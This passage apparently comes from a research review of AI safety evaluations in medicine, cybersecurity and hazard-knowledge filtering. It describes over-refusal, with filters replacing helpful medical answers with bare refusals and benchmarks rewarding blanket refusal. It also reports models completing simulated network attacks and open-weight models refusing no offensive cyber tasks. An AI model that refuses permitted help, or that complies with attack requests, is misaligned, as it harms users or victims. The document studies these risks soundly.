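HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests a wider range of health conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which 262 physicians helped to create. The model being tested replies to the user's last message, and another model grades the reply against the criteria for that conversation, adding points for good features and subtracting points for bad ones.

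A single total score can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a perfect reply earns 10 points. One reply meets every positive criterion but loses 4 points for a mistake, while another makes no mistakes but omits useful details worth 4 points. Both score 60%, though the first could be much more dangerous.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures medical capability with HealthBench and safety with a separate test, PatientSafetyBench. PatientSafetyBench covers risks to patients such as harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation. A model scores each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 or 2 count as safe. On a sample of replies, clinicians agreed with the safe or unsafe label 88.8% of the time.

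Models can also give unsafe answers to ordinary patients' questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues that used 222 patient questions. In that test, 5–13% of the answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were unsafe.

### Early tests of unethical requests

Tests of misuse in healthcare developed separately. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 harmful requests that break the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics, for example by asking for help hiding a medical error. A check with 25 doctors confirmed that the requests broke the principles. GPT-3.5 rated how fully each model complied with 900 of the requests, from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for full compliance.

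Medical models complied with the requests more than safety-trained general models did. Their average scores ranged from 1.90 to 2.98 on the half of the requests that GPT-4 wrote. But their developers had apparently not given them safety training, so the comparison does not show that medical knowledge made them comply.

Models also complied more with requests written by GPT-4 than with those written by Llama 2, which used less medical jargon. This fits the idea that safety training works less well on technical language, although the two sets of requests may differ in other ways.

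Han and colleagues then trained three medical models on examples of safe refusals. General examples reduced harmful answers to medical requests, and the same number of medical examples reduced them more. Neither noticeably lowered the models' scores on medical exams. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024), which introduced another medical benchmark, found that models had improved more in accuracy than in safety.

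*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 prompts at four levels, from harmless to severely harmful, in both direct and disguised wording. A model earns credit for a full answer only if the request is harmless, and for a refusal only if the request is harmful. A cautious answer earns 1 point at the mild level, 0.5 at the moderate level and nothing at the severe level.

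Disguising the requests lowered models' safety scores. It made harmful requests look more innocent, as intended, but it also made harmless ones look suspicious, so models misjudged both kinds.

The best overall score on CARES was 0.71, for o4-mini. Medalpaca-13B, one of the medical models that did badly on MedSafetyBench, scored 0.70. But the scoring heavily rewards refusal. If the four levels were equally common, as they were when Chen and colleagues generated the original prompts, a model that refused everything would score 0.75, higher than any model they tested. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell harmful medical requests from harmless ones.

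### MEDHARM

MEDHARM, introduced in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), focuses on requests that could lead to serious physical injury. Several models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds filtered and rewrote them. The final set has 1,100 queries, split evenly across ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug-assisted sexual assault. About 40% of the queries sound like questions from a professional.

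The researchers report two harm rates. The unsafe rate is the share of queries that produce any unsafe medical content. The actionable rate counts only answers with concrete guidance that someone could use to cause harm. A GPT-5-series model judged the answers. In a sample of 200, it agreed with human labels on 91% of unsafe verdicts and 88% of actionable ones.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable harmful answers |
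|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 31.7% |
| **Medical models** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe-Beta 7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe-Beta 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
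| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 53.5% |
| JSL-Med Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 57.2% |
| **Models tested through commercial services** | | |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The unsafe rate averaged 35.4% for the medical models, 20.4% for the general models and 5.2% for the commercial models. The commercial models are also the most capable in the table, but greater capability did not always come with a lower unsafe rate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a lower rate than three of the commercial models, and GPT-5.5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.3.

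Small differences mean little because the judge disagreed with people on about one verdict in eleven. Llama's rate may also be low because the model refuses readily, as it did on the Shanghai AI Lab's chemistry questions. Li, Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 harmless medical questions but used them to test filters, so MEDHARM does not show which models refuse too much.

Some severe weaknesses are not visible in averages across categories. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries about chemical and biological weapons, and these made up about 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers. The general models did worst on queries about the criminal use of anaesthesia, with unsafe rates from 11.8% to 72.7%. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that these queries share much of their vocabulary with legitimate medical teaching.

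### What further medical training did

A fairer test of medical training compares a medical model with the model its developers started from. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an unsafe rate of 1.6%. The rate was 61.2% for its UltraMedical version, but only 4.8% for another version with further medical training.

Even training unrelated to medicine can weaken refusal slightly. A version of the same Llama model trained further on general conversation had an unsafe rate of 4.5%, almost the same as the safer medical version. The sharp increase in UltraMedical therefore seems to depend on how its developers trained it, since medical content alone did not have this effect in the safer medical version.

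The paper presents Llama 3.1 Aloe-Beta as an exception because medical training lowered its unsafe rate from 59.7% to 23.9%. The training data included safety examples, but the developers started from a version of Llama without safety training, which left much more room for improvement. Aloe-Beta still gave unsafe answers far more often than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is good evidence that medical and safety training can be combined, but it does not show that the combination preserves safety training a model already has.

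Li, Sun and colleagues also argue that medical training makes harmful answers more specific and easier to act on. The actionable rate rose from 1.5% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 47.5% in UltraMedical, but this was because UltraMedical gave many more unsafe answers. About 78% of its unsafe answers were actionable, compared with 82–94% for the three general models in the table. Across all seven medical models, the share ranged from 77% to 91%. The overall figures support the claim that medical training can greatly increase the number of actionable harmful answers, but not that it makes a typical unsafe answer more actionable.

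The training data may be part of the problem. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate all 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in HealthCareMagic, a medical training set. Only 27.68% scored 1 or 2 for harmfulness, which counts as safe. A model that imitates the other answers could become worse at advising patients even as it learns more medicine. However, the ratings concern advice to patients and do not explain why some medical models help with poisoning.

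None of these comparisons shows that medical knowledge itself caused the unsafe behaviour, because MEDHARM does not measure how much medicine the models learned from further training. A developer could also weaken a model's refusals without teaching it much medicine. The results do show that a model's medical label is a poor guide to how it will respond to misuse.

### The cost of blocking harmful queries

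Filters greatly reduced unsafe responses from the least safe models. When Li, Sun and colleagues put the filter Llama Guard in front of OpenBioLLM, the unsafe rate fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. Three open filters each blocked about 95% to 99% of the harmful queries. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46%, but it almost never blocked a harmless question.

The open filters wrongly blocked more harmless questions. Llama Guard blocked roughly 6–7% of them. The paper gives two different figures for ShieldGemma, 5.3% and 1.3%, so its error rate is uncertain. The harmless questions were exam questions from MedQA, and real questions about overdose or palliative care may resemble harmful requests more closely.

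Blocking also removed useful advice. Li, Sun and colleagues scored whether each reply avoided harmful detail while still giving helpful medical guidance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 96.2% without a filter but only 1.3% with Llama Guard, because the filter replaced its careful replies with a standard refusal. The filter reduced the model's unsafe rate only from 1.6% to 0.1%.

This drawback matters most when the person asking is in danger. Someone who asks about an overdose may need an emergency number, which a bare refusal doesn't give. In NOHARM, leaving out urgent help would count as an error of omission. A developer could reduce the problem by adding emergency advice to the message shown after a block, or by letting a well-behaved model write its own refusal.

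### Harms that depend on local rules

Misuse in healthcare can look like routine paperwork and involve no poison or weapon. For example, a letter justifying a doctor's decision to refer patients to the doctor's own private clinic can break Brazil's code of medical ethics. D'addario built Medical Malice around such cases in Brazil's public health system. Its 214,219 prompts cover seven categories, including corruption, discrimination, privacy violations and abuse of patients.

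Grok-4 wrote the prompts in Portuguese while playing 12 roles, such as a corrupt administrator and a dishonest patient, and explained why each request was wrong. D'addario removed refusals and badly formatted entries but describes no review by doctors or lawyers, so some explanations may misstate the rules. The paper also reports no model test results, so it shows what a local safety test could cover but not how often models would fail it.

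These cases suggest that medical knowledge may reduce misuse as well as errors. A model cannot reliably refuse requests that break a rule it doesn't know, so learning more about Brazilian medical law could help. Its developer would still have to train it to follow the rule, perhaps from a written policy, as Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose in *PolicyAlign*.

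## Safety tests in coding and cybersecurity

A model's mistake in healthcare mainly endangers the patient whose doctor relies on it, but a mistake in code can let an attacker into the software, perhaps years later and without the programmer noticing. Tests that check whether a model writes insecure code measure this harm by error. Other tests measure a model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, which matters for harm by misuse.

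### Programs that work but are not secure

Most coding benchmarks check only whether a program does its job, so an insecure program can pass. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested the same programs for both function and security. Eleven models were asked to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle requests from the public. Each model had to build 28 applications, including a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 frameworks (standard toolkits for web programming), for a total of 392 tasks.

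Vero and colleagues first checked whether each program met its specification. They then ran attacks that security experts had written for that application, and counted the program as insecure if any attack succeeded. A program that withstands these attacks may still be insecure, so the reported security scores could be too high. The researchers preferred this method to automatic code scanners, which miss some flaws and report others that don't exist.

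The benchmark produces two scores, the share of all programs that work and the share that work and also resist every attack. The share of working programs that an attacker could exploit is then

exploitable share = 1 − (share that work and resist) / (share that work).

OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs. 60% of its programs worked, but only about 29% both worked and resisted the attacks, so about 52% of its working programs were exploitable (1 − 29/60). That share was close to half for the other models too. o3-mini had the highest percentage of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 35%. Its six-point lead over o1 is uncertain because the two models each made only one attempt at each task, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly five points.

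The main results include no human programmers, so they do not show whether the models wrote less secure code than people would have. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have become much better at coding since then, so neither the 60% nor the 35% describes what a programmer would get today.

### Does security improve with coding ability?

Models that wrote more working programs also had higher combined scores in BaxBench. But if about half of every model's working programs are exploitable, a model that writes more working programs produces more insecure programs as well as more secure ones. An invented example with 100 programs from each of two models shows this.

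| Invented model | Do not work | Work and resist attack | Work but are exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak programmer | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong programmer | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The stronger model's combined score is three times as high, but it has also written three times as many programs that work but are exploitable. A program that doesn't work is fairly harmless, because its user will notice and not install it. The two models are equally risky for a programmer who keeps asking until something works, since half of the working programs from either one are exploitable.

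This differs from the NOHARM results in healthcare, where more capable models tended to give safer advice. Leaving out an urgent test makes medical advice worse by any standard, but a program with a security hole can still get full marks on an ordinary coding benchmark. Developers who train and select models using such benchmarks may therefore get code that works better but is no more secure.

Other BaxBench results suggest that knowledge helps somewhat. The models did better with popular languages such as Python and JavaScript. In less common frameworks, fewer programs worked, and a larger share of the working ones were vulnerable. A model that knew those frameworks better might therefore make fewer security mistakes as well as fewer ordinary ones.

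Clearer instructions improved the programs' function more than their security. When Vero and colleagues replaced a plain description with a precise technical specification, GPT-4o's share of working programs rose by 9.6 points, but its share of programs that also resisted attack rose by 1.9. About four-fifths of the net gain in working programs therefore came from exploitable ones. That proportion was lower for o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two shares rose by 5.8 and 3.9 points.

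### What asking for secure code changes

Vero and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the better models to write secure code. One was a general instruction to follow good security practice. It considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made no significant difference to the others. Vero and colleagues conclude that anticipating security flaws takes strong reasoning.

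The other reminder listed the flaws that were likely in each application and explained how to avoid them. Every model that received it reached its highest combined score, but the total number of working programs generally fell. Few programmers could write such a list in advance, so this result is best read as an upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve.

In some applications, including the forum, reminders raised the share of secure programs from a minority to almost all. The models must already have known how to write secure versions. As with refusal, knowing what is safe did not ensure safe behaviour, and in this case no one was trying to misuse the model.

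One reason may be that secure programs need extra code. They were on average 5.9% longer than exploitable ones for the same task. The difference was 15.1% for the calculator, where the shortest solution is unsafe and a secure one has to check what the user typed. A model that has learned to write the simplest program that passes its tests would leave out those checks.

### Why attack skill should follow coding ability

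To find a flaw, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code and work out how it will behave in situations its writer did not expect. Exploiting the flaw means writing a program, running it, studying why it failed and trying again. Programmers do much the same when they fix an ordinary bug, and maintainers often have to reproduce a security flaw before they can repair it. It would be hard to train a model to do the maintainer's job without also teaching it a large part of the attacker's.

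Hazard knowledge and general capability probably overlap more in coding and cybersecurity than in chemistry. A computer can check whether a program works or an attack succeeds, so models can practise both by trial and error, whereas testing a chemical procedure requires a laboratory.

Attack skill should therefore rise closely with coding ability. Scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose with general capability in the 2024 comparison, but hands-on tests better show whether a model can carry out an attack.

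### Single challenges and complete attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes its two kinds of hands-on test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Narrow tasks each test a particular skill. To compare open-weight models with frontier models, AISI used 70 of these tasks, from some for people with a technical background but little security experience to eight that require more than ten years in the field. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

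In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on single challenges but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A modest gain in reliability at each step can produce such a difference without a sudden new ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets one try at each and succeeds at each independently. With a 90% chance per step, it completes the attack 0.9³² of the time, or about 3%. With a 99% chance, it completes the attack about 72% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative.

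AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

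AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so these results measure the models' skill, not the help a member of the public could expect. Thesis9 notes that the simulation also had no security team watching the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attack on a well-defended company would be harder. The test still shows a large increase in skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same simulation.

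The newer models are also better at programming and at long tasks in general, so the results fit the prediction that attack skill rises with general ability. But they do not establish it, because developers may also have trained the newer models specifically for security work.

The design of the ranges also creates part of the relationship between performance on them and general capability. When a model stops halfway through an attack, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Sustaining a plan is a general ability, so a model could rank higher without learning anything new about security.

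### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on many tests.

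Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain.

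Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a difference. For example, the April version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

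The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

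Reports from people who used Mythos Preview also varied. The browser maker Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers, though Mythos Preview found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

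Neither case settles the question. Curl may have had few flaws left to find, so even a much better model would have had little chance to outperform an older one. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same budget to search the same programs, preferably ones that no AI tool had already checked.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That advantage could still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report. A team that can check 100 reports a week would find 80 real flaws with a tool whose reports are right 80% of the time, but only 20 with one that is right 20% of the time.

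### What being ahead of trend means

"Seven months ahead of trend" means that Mythos Preview's cyber score in April was about what the straight-line trend predicted for November. The claim that one general ability drives everything is instead about how a model's cyber score compares with its scores in other subjects.

The cyber index contains only cyber benchmarks, so it cannot be used to tell whether Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is specific to cybersecurity. A single ability could explain the whole lead if the model was also seven months ahead in mathematics, science and ordinary programming. If it was only two months ahead in those subjects, about five months of the lead would be specific to cybersecurity, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it more on security tasks.

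The apparent difference between exploiting and finding flaws is not strong evidence for separate abilities, because one underlying ability would also produce uneven gains if older models were already near the limit on one task and far from it on the other. Large jumps still create a practical problem for anyone who uses a general trend to predict danger. Even if cyber skill follows general capability on average, a single release can reach a level of skill half a year before the trend predicts.

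### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a single ability determined performance in every area, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, should be about as far behind the best closed models in cybersecurity as they are in general capability.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on The Last Ones, which tests long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models of its time. The upper estimate of seven months therefore understates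 DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

Epoch AI got a similar result from its cyber index in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months. It measured the length of task that models could handle, defined as the time the task takes a person. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

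The lag in general capability looks shorter. Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the same model performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as a closed model released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights followed in November, which implies a cyber lag of four or five months.

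| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
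| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 93 days |

Open-weight models thus seem to lag further in cybersecurity than in general capability, by anywhere from zero to three or four months. This is slight evidence that cyber skill is partly separate from general capability. Makers of closed models may have put more effort into security work, for example. But GLM-5.2's lag also differed by almost three months between two kinds of cyber test, so task length may matter as much as subject. General scores that rely more on short questions would make open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones.

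The lag matters because a company can monitor, filter or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar skill becomes available without the same safeguards. Mythos 5, the June model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, was modestly better on cyber tests than Mythos Preview. If the new ranges are representative, attackers could download a model roughly as skilled as Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic restricted access to it.

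Refusals offered little protection in the open-weight models that evaluators tested. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its work with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Developers' choices probably explain these weak safeguards better than a lack of skill does.

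Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, so a weaker model could be more useful than its average score suggests, at least against targets where one success is enough.

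### The rise in attacks since September 2026

For a while, AI's skill at cyberattacks rose without a matching rise in attacks. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

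In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their systems, published a warning titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers combined software that others had built to test defences with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, adds that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems.

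The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the AI agents no capability that a typical attacker would lack. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. According to the agency, good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Access and cost therefore seem to explain these attacks better than advances in the most skilled models do. The rise began in September, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the model cannot have started it. According to Johnson, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that many of the groups the company tracks rely on older models. An attacker looking for systems that were left unsecured gains more from checking thousands of them cheaply than from being able to break into a well-defended one.

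A test of the most advanced skill can therefore be a poor guide to when harm will begin. A model that fails on Zero Energy may still be able to attack a neglected server, and many such models are already in circulation. The most advanced skill can still do harm, too. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation.

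The NCSC's report of "a marked rise" doesn't give a rate or show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. These attacks also leave many traces, so the agency may have noticed a larger share of them than of stealthier attacks by people. The agency warned that future tools may be stealthier, in which case reported attacks could fall while actual attacks rose.

Faster attackers also make insecure code more dangerous. Nine of the 13 kinds of weakness that BaxBench tests for appear on a well-known list of the 25 most dangerous, so a carelessly written program is likely to contain a flaw that attackers already look for. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. This applies equally to new programs written by a model, although the NCSC and other experts attribute the current problem to decades of outdated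 and neglected systems rather than to AI-written code.

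## Training experiments that change hazard knowledge or safety behaviour

In a training experiment, researchers train two models that differ in one respect, such as whether their training text included hazardous biology, and then measure how else the models differ. Comparisons between released models can't isolate a single change in this way.

Removing hazard knowledge should lower general scores as well as the hazard score if one ability drives them all (the deep reading), but only the hazard score if the abilities are separate (the contingent reading).

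### Unlearning in finished models

The 2024 WMDP paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU alongside the benchmark. RMU trains a finished model a little further, pushing its internal activity towards a random pattern on hazardous text while keeping it unchanged on harmless text.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied RMU to five newer models. The general score in the table is an average across questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science.

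| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | General score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.2% → 22.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.8% → 33.5% | 75.8% → 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.6% → 28.0% | 63.9% → 56.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.8% → 29.7% | 73.2% → 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 37.0% | 71.9% → 51.6% |

Every model lost general knowledge, and settings that suppressed hazardous biology more strongly tended to damage harmless virology more. We would expect this if hazardous and general knowledge were closely linked. But the two 14-billion-parameter models lost 7 and 21 points, so much of the damage may depend on how well the method suits a particular model. An imprecise method can damage both kinds of knowledge even if they are separate.

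A multiple-choice score near 25% also overstates how much hazard knowledge RMU removed. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, the larger Qwen model answered 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrongly and refused almost none. Yet 13.8% of its answers, including some wrong ones, still contained concrete hazardous detail according to at least one of three AI judges, compared with 45.0% before unlearning. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were concrete, the share after unlearning was 38.7%.

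### Filtering hazardous biology out of training

Filtering removes the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of the same text.

The researchers built the filter by having a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strong version removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

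The researchers used two versions of WMDP's biology test with answers that are harder to guess. In the first, the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. The second kept the options but left out the easily guessed questions. On that version, filtering lowered scores by less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. The filtered models showed no overall decline on tests outside biology, including general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

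This fits the contingent reading, with two reservations. First, the test of harmless biology covered school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. It therefore could not detect a loss in the subjects closest to the filtered material, which a vaccine researcher would need most. Second, the unfiltered model was weak, scoring about 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, while some current models score above 80%. The deep reading is about what a very capable model could infer, and this model could probably infer little.

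The effect of filtering lasted longer than that of earlier methods. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore that knowledge, more than ten times as many as models whose safeguards were added only after training.

That is still not much protection in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse it would cost less than $100. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* notes that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

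Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of the knowledge that filtering removed. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read the paper without the model's help, which limits the added danger. The result still fits part of the deep reading, because the filter removed facts but left the general ability to use them.

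### Does filtering weaken as models grow?

In the experiments so far, filtering has worked better in larger models, although it should work less well there if capable models can infer what they were never taught.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small cannot learn dangerous knowledge well enough for it to be measured. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens inside them.

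After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document removal, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did not do noticeably worse in unrelated subjects, though token removal slightly lowered their biology scores.

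*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method stores each dual-use subject in a separate module, so a developer can include the module for trusted users and remove it for everyone else. Without the module, the model closely matched one trained on filtered data, and the separation improved with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much a model improves in a field that its training data left out. They used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and trained versions with and without viral proteins. The models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements.

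Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) without training on any viral proteins. On this evidence, perhaps a third of the improvement came with general ability, which fits the deep reading, and the rest needed viral data.

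That split is approximate. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, while scores for some others hardly changed. The filtered data also still contained non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so some of the 36% may come from these near-copies rather than general ability. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

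All of these models are small by current standards. A model that reasons at length may reconstruct things that a 5-billion-parameter model cannot, and the trend could then reverse.

### What developers have reported

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model lost a third of the 8.7 points it had above chance. Its scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

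The unfiltered model had so little hazard knowledge that the result is a weak guide to what would happen with a model that scores 80%. Overly strict filters mainly damaged harmless chemistry and biology. Filters are also hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues added a second check to their filter, using the classifier that best recognised artificial examples of harmful documents, but this made the filter worse and the hazard score rose slightly.

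OpenAI also removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weight release, according to a company description quoted in Fortune (2025). OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b still answered 73.3% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly. But a filter aimed mainly at biology might not remove chemistry knowledge, and nobody outside the company can measure the filter's effect without an unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

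### What a model needs to know to behave safely

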